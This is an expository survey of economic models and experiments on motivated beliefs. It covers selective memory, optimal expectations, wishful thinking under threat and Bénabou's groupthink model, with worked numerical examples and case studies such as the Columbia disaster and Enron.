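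People also tend to remember situations like the one they are in. A student sitting down to a physics test may think mainly of earlier physics tests. If she recalls passes and failures equally easily, she still ends up with correct beliefs about the results of whatever she does. She may be wrong about things she never tries, but so may someone with a perfect memory.

Mood is a more serious alternative explanation, since cheerful people might remember good news simply because it matches how they feel. Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, found that people recalled positive feedback better than negative feedback even when in a bad mood. Motive and similarity may also work together. In the model of Maier and Quint (2025), in *The Interaction of Memory Imperfections*, people who put little effort into remembering are better able to use similarity to bias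 their recall in their own favour.

Extreme experiences are easy to remember, whether they are good or bad. Suppose an investment has an ordinary year 90% of the time, a crash 5% of the time and an equally large boom 5% of the time. An investor who remembers every crash and boom but only half of the ordinary years will think that crashes happen 9% of the time. She gets the average return right, because she exaggerates booms just as much, but she overestimates the risk. If she is risk-averse, she may move to a safer investment. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why investors seem implausibly afraid of risk. The effect can reverse for very lopsided gambles such as lotteries, where the extreme outcome is a huge prize.

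### When people choose to forget and know it

In *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent*, Hagenbach and Koessler (2021) make the opposite assumptions. Self 1 sees the news and decides whether to memorise it, perhaps by writing it down. Self 2 knows this and uses Bayes' rule to interpret a missing memory. Neither self has a present bias, but both care directly about what Self 2 believes. Unlike in Bénabou and Tirole's game, the student can record good marks as well as bad ones.

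This can make self-deception impossible. Suppose marks run from 0 to 100 and Self 2 assumes she got 0 whenever she finds no mark. A student who got 30 would rather remember 30 than believe she got 0, so she writes it down, and so does every other student who got more than 0. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that an equilibrium with full memory exists for several broad kinds of preference, including those of someone who enjoys a good self-image or looks forward to future success.

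Now suppose that notes sometimes get lost. A blank may be an accident, so Self 2 can no longer assume the worst, and Self 1 can hide behind the accidents. If all marks are equally likely, the student cares only about thinking well of herself, and a fraction f of her notes go missing, she deliberately forgets every mark below

100 × √f / (1 + √f)

When a quarter of her notes go missing, she forgets every mark below 33. If she finds no note, she estimates her mark at exactly 33, so she wouldn't want to correct the estimate if her real mark were lower. Even if only one note in 100 goes missing, she forgets marks below 9.

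She forgets differently if the mark also helps her make a decision. Suppose she can take an advanced course that is worth as many points to her as her mark but takes effort equivalent to 33 points, and that each point she believes she scored gives her a third of a point of pleasure. If half of her notes go missing, she remembers marks below about 26 and above about 48 and forgets those in between. When she remembers no mark, she takes the course, which would be a serious mistake if her mark were 10 but not if it were 40. As before, she forgets mediocre results but not disastrous ones, although her motive here is pleasure rather than effort.

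### Do people correct for their own forgetting?

People who know that they forget can still draw the wrong conclusion from what they remember. Suppose the student knows she took 1,000 tests and notices that she remembers only 750. If she assumes that the missing 250 were like the others, she will still estimate her pass rate at 0.67. If she knows that she never forgets a pass, she can infer that all 250 were failures and correct her estimate to 0.5. Fudenberg and colleagues show that awareness of forgetting does not change the equilibria as long as the agent believes she forgets all outcomes at the same rate.

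A little more awareness can make things worse. In one of their examples, a person who succeeds 20% of the time remembers only 3% of her failures. She thinks she succeeds 89% of the time, so she takes on a quick job when she should do nothing. If she believed that she remembered 12% of her failures, she would put her success rate at 50% and choose a slow, careful job that loses her even more. (This needs someone who doesn't count her attempts, since subtraction would give her the right answer.)

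An experimenter can test whether people correct for selective memory by changing what they remember and seeing whether their beliefs change too. Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, asked people to list courses they had done well or badly in, then had them talk to a language model about three of their successes or three of their failures, chosen at random. A week later, they recalled 72% of the courses they had discussed and 46% of the others. Successes made up 62.7% of the courses remembered by the group that had discussed successes and 41.8% of those remembered by the group that had discussed failures, a gap of 20.9 percentage points. The groups' estimates of the share of successes in the original list differed by 16.5 points. With full correction, the estimates would not have differed, and Conlon could not rule out that there was no correction at all.

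When people could choose what to talk about, 45% wanted to discuss only successes and 10% only failures. Many said they liked thinking about times when they did well. Hardly anyone mentioned the effect on their later memory or beliefs, even among those who knew they would be paid for accuracy. So people may end up with a rosy memory because they enjoy reminiscing, without wanting to believe anything false. To an observer, this looks just like motivated memory. But correcting the belief would help someone who doesn't realize that reminiscing has skewed their memory, and could hurt someone who takes pleasure in the belief itself.

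Conlon's participants had no particular reason to be suspicious of the conversations. They might have been warier about their own mistakes. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues studied memory for such mistakes in three experiments in 2026, in *I would not have done that*. In the first, 300 people hunted for black squares on a grid and lost a point for each white one they touched. About two minutes later, they could earn a bonus by repeating their guesses exactly. They touched 13.8 white squares on average in the original round but only 8.6 when repeating it. Most realised that the second number was lower, but those who thought the two were equal had left out about five mistakes. A separate group, who only estimated their mistakes, said 7.3 when the true figure was 12.5. This suggests that people were somewhat aware of forgetting their mistakes but didn't correct for it much. It doesn't prove a motive,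 since people also filled gaps in their memory with what they would do now that they knew the answers.

Outside the laboratory, Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, found that people overestimated how often they had been to the gym, and that those who overestimated most were the most overoptimistic about future visits. If people corrected for their biased memory, the error would not carry over into their forecasts. Sial and colleagues also estimate that people with more biased memories are no more present-biased than others, only less aware of their present bias. This counts against Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that weaker willpower goes with more forgetting, at least for exercise.

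Some evidence suggests that people can do better. *Memory Manipulation* cites evidence that laypeople base their judgments partly on how hard it was to remember something. Amelio and Zimmermann note that recall seems less biased when people know that a memory test is coming. But people who expect a test may just take more care to remember, so this doesn't show that they would recognize a biased memory once they had one.

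Hagenbach and Koessler propose a sharper test that varies how easy the news is to memorise. In the example with marks, a student who understands that she forgets selectively forgets marks below 33 when a quarter of her notes go missing, but only those below 9 when one in 100 does. Their naive student assumes that any mark she can't recall was average, so she forgets every mark below 50 however reliable her notes are.

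## Choosing beliefs for the pleasure they give: optimal expectations

A worker in a dangerous factory has a reason to believe it is safe, even if the belief doesn't make her more eager to work. Without it, she would spend her days afraid. George Akerlof and William Dickens built an economic model of such workers in 1982. As Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) describe it in *Optimal Expectations*, people choose an industry knowing how hazardous it is and that they will play down the hazards once they are in the job. Later they decide whether to spend money on safety.

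If no safety equipment is for sale, believing that the factory is safe spares the worker fear and does her no harm. Once equipment is available, the same belief can keep her from buying a helmet. According to FEE's *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors*, a short article from a free-market foundation, Akerlof and Dickens saw this as a reason for safety legislation.

### Balancing pleasure against mistakes

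Brunnermeier and Parker turned the idea into a general theory. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so hopeful beliefs give them anticipatory utility now. But they also act on those beliefs, which leads to worse decisions. For example, a person in the model who enjoys expecting to be rich tomorrow cannot save as if she will be poor.

Optimal expectations are the beliefs that give a person the highest total happiness over her life, on average. Her happiness in each period depends on both what she gets and what she looks forward to, and the total for any set of beliefs assumes that she acts on them. The average uses the true probabilities, since these determine what happens to her. She can misjudge the odds, but she can't believe that something impossible will happen. For example, she may be sure that she will win the lottery, but only if she has a ticket.

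In Bénabou and Tirole's memory game, Self 0 hides bad news because it would reduce Self 1's effort. In the optimal expectations model, any change in behaviour caused by the chosen belief is a pure loss, which people accept because they enjoy the belief.

### A simplified example

Brunnermeier and Parker study investors and savers, but a simpler example has the same trade-off. Suppose the student can bet on passing an exam. She chooses a stake a, wins a if she passes, and pays a²/2 whether or not she passes. Her true chance of passing is p, and she believes it is b.

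She expects to gain ba − a²/2, which is largest when a = b, so she stakes b. On average she really gains pb − b²/2, but she looks forward to gaining b²/2. If anticipation has a weight of s, compared with 1 for what she really gets, her well-being is

W = pb − b²/2 + s × b²/2

This is highest at b = p/(1 − s), or at certainty (b = 1) if that is more than 1. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.2, the best belief is 0.75.

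| Belief b | Real average gain | Weighted pleasure of anticipation | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (accurate) | 0.180 | 0.036 | 0.216 |
| 0.75 (optimal) | 0.169 | 0.056 | 0.225 |
| 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |

The first bit of optimism does the student almost no harm. If she raises her belief from 0.60 to 0.61, she gains about 0.0012 in pleasure and loses only 0.00005 through a worse bet, because a stake very close to the best one is nearly as good. In general, a bias of e adds s(pe + e²/2) to her pleasure and reduces her real gain by e²/2. When e is small, e² is tiny compared with e, so the added pleasure is first-order and the loss only second-order. Some optimism is therefore always optimal in this example, as long as she gets any pleasure from anticipation and has some chance of passing. But the loss grows with the bias, and at a belief of 0.90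 it cancels the added pleasure, leaving her no better off than if she had been accurate.

Raising the stakes doesn't necessarily make her more realistic. If every payoff were 100 times as large, the best belief would still be 0.75, because the pleasure and the loss would grow by the same factor. She becomes more realistic only if mistakes cause larger losses without the prospect becoming more pleasant.

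Brunnermeier and Parker give anticipation the same weight as the outcome, which in this example would make the student certain of passing. The investors in their model never become certain that an asset will rise, because they would then bet everything on it and could be left with nothing, and in the model the first penny is infinitely valuable to a person who has nothing. They still take bigger risks than accurate beliefs would justify, and will even buy an asset that loses money on average if it is enough like a lottery ticket.

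Choosing beliefs for pleasure is also enough to make investors disagree with each other. In one example, an asset has a 0.75 chance of rising by 20% and a 0.25 chance of falling by 60%, so its average return is zero. Investors with accurate beliefs would not trade it. When investors have optimal expectations, its price settles 1.4% lower, and they split into two equally happy groups. At that price, 78% of them overestimate the chance of a rise at 0.82 and buy the asset, while the other 22% put the chance at only 0.38 and bet against it.

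### How could anyone choose a belief?

To settle on 0.75, some part of the student's mind has to know that the true chance is 0.6. The theory doesn't specify how the mind would arrive at the best belief, although Brunnermeier and Parker suggest two processes. One is selective memory. If she forgets half of her failures and never doubts her memory, she will come to believe that her chance is 0.75. But if her true chance were 0.3, the best belief would be 0.375, and she would reach it by forgetting 29% of her failures. A fixed habit of forgetting therefore can't produce the best belief in every case.

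Their other suggestion is that people start out optimistic and use careful thought to restrain their optimism, thinking harder when a mistake would do more harm. For example, a researcher may assume that a paper will be easy to write until someone asks her to present it next week. This suggestion seems more plausible, though the process would only approximate the optimal belief.

It is also odd that the student never notices her bias. If she knew how her beliefs came about, she could multiply 0.75 by 0.8 and recover the truth. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is hard-wired and subconscious, and that people don't know their beliefs may be biased. That makes the model consistent, but it in effect assumes the complete naivety that Bénabou and Tirole thought implausible.

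The optimal bias also depends on when the belief is formed. Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, considers someone deciding whether to hire a tent for a wedding reception. If she forms her belief about the weather before she decides, optimism could leave her guests in the rain, so the optimal bias is small or zero. If she forms it after hiring the tent, it can no longer affect her decision, so she can be certain of sunshine.

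One way to limit such fantasies is to make it mentally costly to depart from the evidence. Burgh and Melo (2023), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, work out what people would then believe for a wide range of possible costs. With the most familiar one, they arrive at the same rule that Mayraz derives without anyone choosing a belief at all:

believed odds = true odds × e^(ψ × payoff difference)

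Here the odds compare one outcome with another, the payoff difference is how much better the first outcome is, and ψ measures the person's optimism. Suppose the factory worker has a 20% chance of an accident that would reduce her well-being by 1 unit. With ψ at 1, she puts the chance at 8.4%. If the accident would reduce her well-being by 2 units, she puts it at 3.3%, so the expected harm she perceives falls from 0.084 to 0.065 even though the accident is worse. Mayraz uses the same reasoning to argue that harsher punishments can encourage crime.

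His rule does not depend on how much people would lose by being wrong. If people get a bonus for accuracy, their bias should shrink under optimal expectations but not under his rule.

### Spiegler's critique

Chen (2013), in *Optimistic versus Pessimistic*, reports two criticisms that the economist Ran Spiegler made of optimal expectations in 2008. Spiegler constructed three lotteries to show that adding an option can change a person's choice even if she doesn't pick the new option. The example below uses invented numbers and keeps the weight on anticipation at 0.2.

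The student can bet on a fair coin toss, winning 10 points or losing 12, or she can stay out. The bet loses 1 point on average. But if she is sure she will win, the pleasure of looking forward to the 10 points is worth 2 points to her. That leaves her 1 point ahead on average, so she believes she will win and takes the bet.

If she is also offered a larger bet that wins 20 points or loses 40, and is still sure of winning, she will choose it and lose 10 points on average for 4 points of pleasure. She will prefer the smaller bet only if she believes her chance of winning is no higher than 74%. Looking forward to the smaller bet is then worth only 0.8 points, less than the 1 point it loses on average. Adding the larger bet therefore leads her to take neither.

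Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, but her choices make it hard to know whether she prefers the smaller bet to no bet. Brunnermeier and Parker had already noticed that options people reject can affect them in this way, and counted this among the theory's matches with real behaviour. In an abstract quoted on the blog *why economics is great* (2007), Spiegler himself discusses the view that a theorist with good enough psychological evidence can disregard such conflicts. That defence would need evidence that people change their estimate of the odds when they are offered another bet.

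Spiegler's second criticism is harder to answer. He proved that a person with optimal expectations never avoids information. If a test leaves any doubt, she can still believe what she likes, so she has no reason to avoid it. Yet some people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse to be tested. The theory could explain this if clear evidence made beliefs harder to distort, because people would then have a reason to avoid such evidence.

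### Shocks, losses and coloured dots

Earlier laboratory tests of wishful thinking produced mixed results. Chen describes an experiment by Mayraz in which people who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices, and larger bonuses for accuracy made no difference. But another team repeated the experiment and found pessimism instead. Nearly all of these studies used the hope of a prize. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people that used the fear of something bad.

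In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand that one direction could bring an electric shock, which the experimenters had adjusted until each person rated its pain at 7 to 9 out of 10. When the pattern tilted that way, a shock followed one time in three. Their answers did not affect the shocks, and they could win money for being right, so they had good reason to report what they saw. The dangerous direction changed between blocks of trials, so a general tendency to see left tilts, for example, could not explain the results.

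People identified 72.3% of the harmless patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the threatening ones. The other experiments took place online and used money instead of shocks.

| Experiment | People | Task | What they feared | Accuracy gap (harmless minus threatening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 points |
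| 3 | 426 | Judge which way eight patterns mostly lean | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Judge whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |
| 5 | 600 | Judge the tilt of one pattern | Losing 50p, or missing a 50p gain | About 14 points for losses, −5 for gains |

Unlike a full Bayesian's errors, these errors did not quite cancel out. In the first experiment, people put the chance that they had seen a threatening pattern at 48.6% on average, when it was really 50%.

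Ambiguous evidence made wishful thinking easier. In each of the first four experiments, the gap was wider for patterns that were harder to identify. In the first experiment, it was about 2.5 points for the two easier difficulty levels and about 8 for the hardest.

Paying more for accuracy mostly didn't help. The larger bonuses were between 20 and 200 times the smaller ones, but in the second experiment the gap was 16.6 points with a bonus of 10p and 17.0 with a bonus of £8. People did care about the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but the pattern had already disappeared and they couldn't look at it again.

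The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. Those who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant bias, while those who never counted were right 73% of the time. A larger bonus reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted, but not among those who never did. People chose whether to count, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a larger bonus seems to reduce bias when it gives people a reason to get better evidence.

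Engelmann and colleagues had started from a version of optimal expectations with a mental cost. Applied to people's stated confidence, it predicts a gap of

2σqZ / (M + 2k)

where Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, q is its probability after a threatening pattern, σ is the weight on anxiety and M is the bonus. The last term, k, is the mental cost of distorting a belief, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. The prediction about clarity held up, but the one about the bonus did not.

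The size of the loss also made little difference. Raising it from 10p to £5 widened the gap by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. A very high mental cost could hide the effect of the bonus, but not the effect of the loss size, because the predicted gap is proportional to Z. However, average anxiety rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, so losing £5 may not have felt anywhere near 50 times as bad as losing 10p.

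Engelmann and colleagues now think that people may be able to deceive themselves without difficulty up to a limit set by the evidence, and not at all beyond it. On this view, fear makes people want a comforting belief, but the evidence limits how far the belief can go. This keeps Akerlof and Dickens's idea that people believe things for comfort, but drops Brunnermeier and Parker's idea that beliefs finely balance pleasure against the harm from worse decisions. It doesn't fully support Mayraz either, because under his rule the bias also grows with the stakes.

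The fifth experiment's results are hard to explain with any of these theories. People faced the same possible payouts, described either as losses from £16 or as gains from zero. They were wishful about losses but slightly pessimistic about gains, although the theories imply that hope should encourage optimism as much as fear does. Some may have been hedging, since answering "no gain" could win them the accuracy bonus when they missed out on the gain. The pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving.

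### Risk and work outside the laboratory

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people were in much the same position as Akerlof and Dickens's workers. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, used a May 2020 survey of American employees who were at home and had no choice about when to return to work. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. Those who were due back sooner were more optimistic about the risk of infection at work and more pessimistic about the risk at home. Any reassurance from employers about workplace precautions would not explain the greater pessimism about home. Unlike Engelmann and colleagues, Orhun and colleagues found that the bias depended on the stakes.

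In a study that Chen cites, however, students were optimistic about their marks a month before the exam and became pessimistic as the results approached. Chen explains this by adding disappointment to the model of optimal expectations, so that high hopes are pleasant now but make a bad result hurt more. Students know that they will learn their marks, unlike workers, who may never find out how risky their workplace was.

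People may also play down a risk to excuse something they want to do. Islam, in *Motivated Risk Assessments*, gave 434 people a café voucher worth either €10 or €1.50 during the pandemic. Those with the larger voucher went to cafés more often, and they lowered their estimates of the risk before they went. But Engelmann and colleagues point out that these people lowered their estimates of the risk to others, not to themselves, so they seem to have been reducing guilt more than fear.

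Comforting beliefs can also lead to worse plans, as Brunnermeier and Parker's theory requires. In the *Motivated Procrastination* experiment, people had four weeks to finish a tedious task without knowing how long it was. When the experimenters gave them more room for motivated reasoning, they became more optimistic about the work ahead and put more of it off. A student who keeps postponing her revision may therefore have persuaded herself that there isn't much left to do, and may have no present bias.

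## Denial that spreads through a group: Bénabou's model of groupthink

A student who persuades herself that there is little left to revise mainly harms herself, but in a joint project, one person's wishful thinking also affects everyone else. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks when it leads the others to deny the truth too. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term groupthink in 1972, using it for the thinking behind foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion.

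In the model, everyone in the group sees the same warning, so nobody learns anything by watching the others. Each person either keeps the warning in mind or denies it by the kind of selective recall in Bénabou and Tirole's memory game. Her motive for denying it is anticipatory utility. She then decides whether to keep working on the project, and her payoff depends partly on what the others decide.

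### Two partners and a warning

Suppose Anna and Ben run a small company and share its profits equally. Each can expand part of the business, which takes 2 points' worth of effort. If their product is sound, each expansion earns 10 points, or 5 for each partner. If it is flawed, each expansion loses 10. The product has a 90% chance of being sound, and if it is flawed, both partners see a warning. They then wait a long time for the results. The payoff they look forward to or dread during the wait has a weight of 0.6, compared with 1 for the payoff they get.

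Without a warning, both expand. After a warning, a partner who faces it stops and a partner who denies it expands. Anna's position is then as follows:

| Ben | Anna | Anna's real result | Hope or dread | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces the warning | Faces it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faces the warning | Denies it | −7 | +6 | −1 |
| Denies the warning | Faces it | −5 | −3 | −8 |
| Denies the warning | Denies it | −12 | +4.8 | −7.2 |

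If Ben faces the warning, Anna should too, since 0 is better than −1. If he denies it, she should deny it, since −7.2 is better than −8. The same goes for Ben, so there are two equilibria, one in which both are realistic and one in which both are in denial. (In a third, each faces the warning 47% of the time, but it is unstable.)

Denial adds 7 points to Anna's real losses whether or not Ben is in denial, 2 in effort and 5 for her share of the failed expansion. But it improves her mood more when he is in denial too. If Ben is realistic, the truth doesn't affect her mood, and denial raises it from 0 to 6. If he is in denial, facing the truth means knowing that he is about to lose her 5 points, and denial raises her mood from −3 to 4.8, a gain of 7.8. Denial therefore leaves Anna better off only when Ben is also in denial, because only then does the gain in mood exceed the 7 points she loses.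 Bénabou calls this principle Mutually Assured Delusion.

When both are in denial, her hope is worth only 4.8 because she knows her own habits and is therefore only 90% sure that the product is sound.

### The general condition

Let θH and θL be what one expansion brings the whole group when the product is sound or flawed, c the effort, s the weight on anticipation and q the chance that there is no warning. Let α be Anna's share of the result of her own work, so that 1 − α measures how much she depends on others. Her recall probability determines her memory reliability r, as in the memory game, and λ is Ben's recall probability, the chance that he faces a warning. If denial takes no effort and nobody discounts the future, Anna's gain from denying a warning is

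s × r × [θH − θL + λ(1 − α)θL] − [c − (1 + s)αθL]

The first part is her relief at thinking the product is sound, and the second bracket is what she loses by expanding a flawed business, which is 10 points in the example. When θL is negative, the relief shrinks as λ rises, so Ben's realism makes her more realistic. The relief grows with λ when θL is positive, and his realism then makes her more inclined to deny the warning.

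For realism and denial both to be equilibria, her relief must be greater when both deny every warning (r = q and λ = 0) than when both face every warning (r = 1 and λ = 1). That requires q(θH − θL) to be more than θH − θL + (1 − α)θL, which rearranges to Bénabou's central condition:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left-hand side, 2 in the example, is the hope that people in denial lose because they can't fully trust good news. The right-hand side, 5 in the example, is the harm done by other people's denial, which a person can avoid thinking about if she denies the warning herself. The condition guarantees that some values of s allow both equilibria. In the example, these are the values between about 0.54 and 0.70. Below that range both partners are always realistic, and above it both are always in denial.

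If Anna worked alone and bore the whole result of her expansion, she would be realistic at any weight up to 1.2. So at a weight of 0.8, two people who would each be realistic working alone will always deny the truth when they work together. Bénabou concludes that denial is most likely in groups whose members share the same fate and can't easily leave.

Worse news can end the denial. If each failed expansion lost 20 points instead of 10, Anna would face the warning even if Ben didn't, because her own mistake would do her too much harm. But when people's fates are tied closely enough, worse news can push a realistic group into denial, because it also increases the harm they expect from each other.

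### When shared optimism helps

Now suppose that even a flawed product earns 2 points per expansion. Anna's share is 1 point, which is less than her effort, so she would still stop if she faced the warning. But if Ben carried on, she would gain a point without any effort. His denial therefore makes the truth less unpleasant for her, and denying it improves her mood by 4.9 points instead of 5.5. With these numbers she denies it anyway. When the choice is closer, one person's denial can make another more realistic.

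Denial benefits both of them here, because each works when the other wants them to. On average, they are 0.12 points better off than if they always faced warnings. Bénabou calls this group morale, and gives team sports and political campaigns as examples. He adds that a can-do attitude may be very useful when people start a business but dangerous once it has grown and has more to lose.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that confidence helps teams. In *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024) used easy and hard general knowledge quizzes to make people more or less confident before a team task. Overconfident people worked harder, and their teams earned more. But the experimenters had produced the confidence, so we can't tell from the results whether people would deny bad news to keep it.

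### From leaders to subordinates

Suppose Ben becomes Anna's boss. His decisions still affect her as much as before, but hers no longer affect him. The table still describes her choices, so she is realistic if he is and denies the warning if he does. His response now depends only on his own payoffs and how much he enjoys hope, so there is only one equilibrium, and his response determines it.

Bénabou proves that something similar can happen when a subordinate has a little influence on the manager. If the manager consistently faces bad news or consistently denies it, the subordinate does the same. The manager doesn't have to threaten anyone or ask them to agree. Employees who could lose their jobs because of a reckless investment have a strong motive to believe it is a good one.

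### Why groups silence the people they meant to protect

Suppose Anna and Ben have both denied the warning and committed their money, and an employee then reminds them of the warning. They can't undo their expansions, so the reminder helps neither of them. It also replaces hope worth 4.8 points with dread worth −6, which leaves each of them 10.8 points worse off. They would rather not listen, and may punish the employee to discourage others from speaking up.

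If the reminder comes before they commit their money, they would both gain by listening, since 0 is much better than −7.2. But they have to do it together. If Anna thinks Ben will ignore the employee, she would rather ignore the employee too.

Now suppose the wait is much longer and anticipation has a weight of 2. After a warning, shared denial is worth 4 points to each partner and shared realism 0, so they agree that nobody should mention the problem. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

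They would choose differently before knowing whether there will be a warning. If they always bury warnings, they can't be sure in good times that they haven't buried one, and this doubt lowers their hope by 4 points. Good times come up nine times in ten, so the habit makes each of them 3.2 points worse off on average. They would therefore both agree in advance to protect anyone who brings bad news, even though they would want to break the agreement when bad news came. Bénabou uses this to explain why organisations appoint devil's advocates and constitutions guarantee free speech.

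Even imperfect protection can be enough. Suppose the weight is the original 0.6, and someone may bring up the warning again just after the partners commit their money, in a way they can't ignore. If the chance of this is above about 8%, Anna does better to face the warning at once, even if Ben doesn't.

This argument assumes that people suspect themselves of burying warnings. If Anna and Ben never suspected this, doubt would not spoil their good times, and at a weight of 2, denial would leave each of them 0.8 points better off on average. They would then have no reason to protect the employee at any stage.

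### The Columbia disaster

In January 2003, a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers feared that the foam had damaged the wing. But according to *Wishful thinking* (Saucet, 2014), NASA managers limited the investigation, arguing that they couldn't do much even if it found a problem. They also refused to have images taken of the wing. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The official report, which Bénabou quotes, blamed NASA's "optimistic organizational thinking" among other things.

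The model predicts denial in projects like this one, where carrying on as normal could be disastrous if the warning was right. The managers were also in a similar position to Anna and Ben after they had committed their money. If nothing could be done, images of a damaged wing would only have made the wait for the landing unbearable, but if something could, the managers gave up the chance to try it.

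Refusing the images is closer to another version of the model, in which people prefer to learn about their prospects later, so they avoid information instead of forgetting it. Bénabou shows that this ignorance can spread in the same way as denial. If a colleague who doesn't want to know makes decisions that add to my risks, finding out becomes more frightening, so I am also less likely to want to know.

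NASA's engineers fit the model less well, because it predicts that they would take their beliefs from their managers. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at up to 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The engineers may have cared less about feeling hopeful, or had less to lose if NASA stopped flying. The model allows for such differences, but the accident is a poor test of it because the model can explain both agreement and disagreement after the fact.

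### Denial or fear?

Employees who stay silent about a failing project may be in denial, or they may know it is failing but be afraid of their boss. We can tell which from what they do in private. A frightened employee says the company is doing well but quietly sells her shares, while one in denial keeps them.

Bénabou gives several examples of people who seem to have believed what they were saying. Employees of the energy company Enron had on average 58% of their pension savings in its shares. They could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. In a study he cites, managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, and slower to sell when prices fell.

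Fear also doesn't explain why a boss would dismiss a private warning. Enron's chief executive received one from a vice-president and didn't heed it, although he had good reason to want to know.

These examples are good evidence that fear is not the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for denial. Enron's employees may never have thought much about their pensions, and the mortgage managers may have been wrong about house prices. They may also have copied each other because they believed their colleagues knew something. Bénabou replies that the main players could easily find much of the worrying data on mortgages, so they had little reason to rely on each other's private information.

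### Experiments

When he published the model, Bénabou noted that no one had formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or a market. Later experiments have tested parts of the idea. Kogan, Schneider and Weber (2025), in *Self-serving biases in beliefs about collective outcomes*, found that people process information about collective outcomes in a self-serving way, much as they do for individual outcomes. In a 2021 version of the paper, the bias was, if anything, stronger when there was a market, which one might have expected to correct it. These results support the assumption that people deceive themselves about shared prospects, but not the claim that this self-deception spreads from person to person.

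Groups can also become overconfident without anyone denying anything. In *Selective Information Sharing and Group Delusion*, Suvorov, van de Ven and Villeval (2024) report an experiment in which people told their teammates about good results more often than bad ones. The teammates didn't allow enough for what they weren't hearing, and the teams became more confident than unbiased sharing would have made them. This is similar to trusting a selective memory, except that other people know about the missing failures. Encouraging people to speak up would help a team like this, but might not help one whose members don't want to listen.

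Saucet adapted the model to groups that make a single joint decision and designed an experiment to test it. In her version, a person has more reason to deny bad news when the others deny it than when alone, and less reason when the others are realistic.

A revealing experiment would change only whether other people's mistakes help or hurt. Pairs of people would see the same warning and learn how their partner had responded to it. In one condition, a partner who ignored the warning would lose money for both of them, and in the other, a partner who ignored it would earn them both a little. If Bénabou is right, a partner's denial should make people more likely to deny the warning in the first condition and less likely in the second. If people instead feared disagreeing or habitually copied others, they would move towards their partner's view in both conditions.

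## Laboratory tests of selective memory: test scores and selfish choices

Most of these models require that people forget unwelcome information more easily than welcome information. To test this, an experimenter has to know what news each person received, wait, and then ask what they remember. It is hard to make the people who got good news comparable with those who got bad news, because someone who does badly on an intelligence test may also have a poor memory and forget her result without wanting to.

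### Good and bad news about intelligence

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, solved this problem by making the feedback partly random. People had ten minutes to solve ten Raven matrices, puzzles in which one finds the shape that completes a pattern. They knew that such tests measure intelligence and that scores correlate with income and education. Zimmermann ranked each person within a group of ten and asked them to estimate the chance that they were in the top half. He then picked three of the other nine at random and told the person whether they had done better or worse than each. Beating at least two of the three counted as good news.

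Suppose the student comes fifth. She did better than five people and worse than four, so she gets good news from the draw about 60% of the time and bad news about 40%. Zimmermann could therefore compare people who had done equally well but, by chance, got different news.

The news was also very informative. A student with no idea of her rank should start by putting her chance of being in the top half at 50%. That chance should fall to 26% if she beat only one of the three, and to 2% if she beat none.

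Both good and bad news changed the beliefs of people who were asked straight away. Among those asked a month later, good news still had its effect, but people who had received bad news believed roughly what they had before it. Zimmermann also asked people after a month how many of the three had beaten them, and paid them for a correct answer. They remembered good news better than bad.

Prati and Saucet repeated this recall test with 294 people in Lyon. Those who had not been put in a particular mood recalled good news correctly 89% of the time and bad news 75% of the time. This 14-point gap was less than half the size of Zimmermann's. When Zimmermann offered a much larger reward for remembering correctly, his gap fell to about 7 points.

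Unlike most of the people in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments on fear, these people did better when the reward gave them more to gain, so many of them must still have had the bad news in memory. This doesn't quite fit the Bénabou–Tirole memory game, in which Self 0 hides the news and Self 1 can't get it back. It looks more like people are reluctant to search their memories but will do so if they have a good enough reason.

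Some people may instead have remembered that they did badly but been unwilling to say so for a small reward. Zimmermann's results on beliefs are open to the same explanation, since rewarding accurate beliefs also reduced the bias. But the experimenter already knew what feedback each person had received, so people had little reason to lie to him about it.

### Were they just in a good mood?

Mood might also explain Zimmermann's result, since cheerful people remember cheerful things more easily. This is a particular worry in laboratories, where most volunteers are students, who tend to be happy. On Prati and Saucet's mood scale, their students in Lyon averaged 15.2, compared with 7.4 for a representative sample of Americans.

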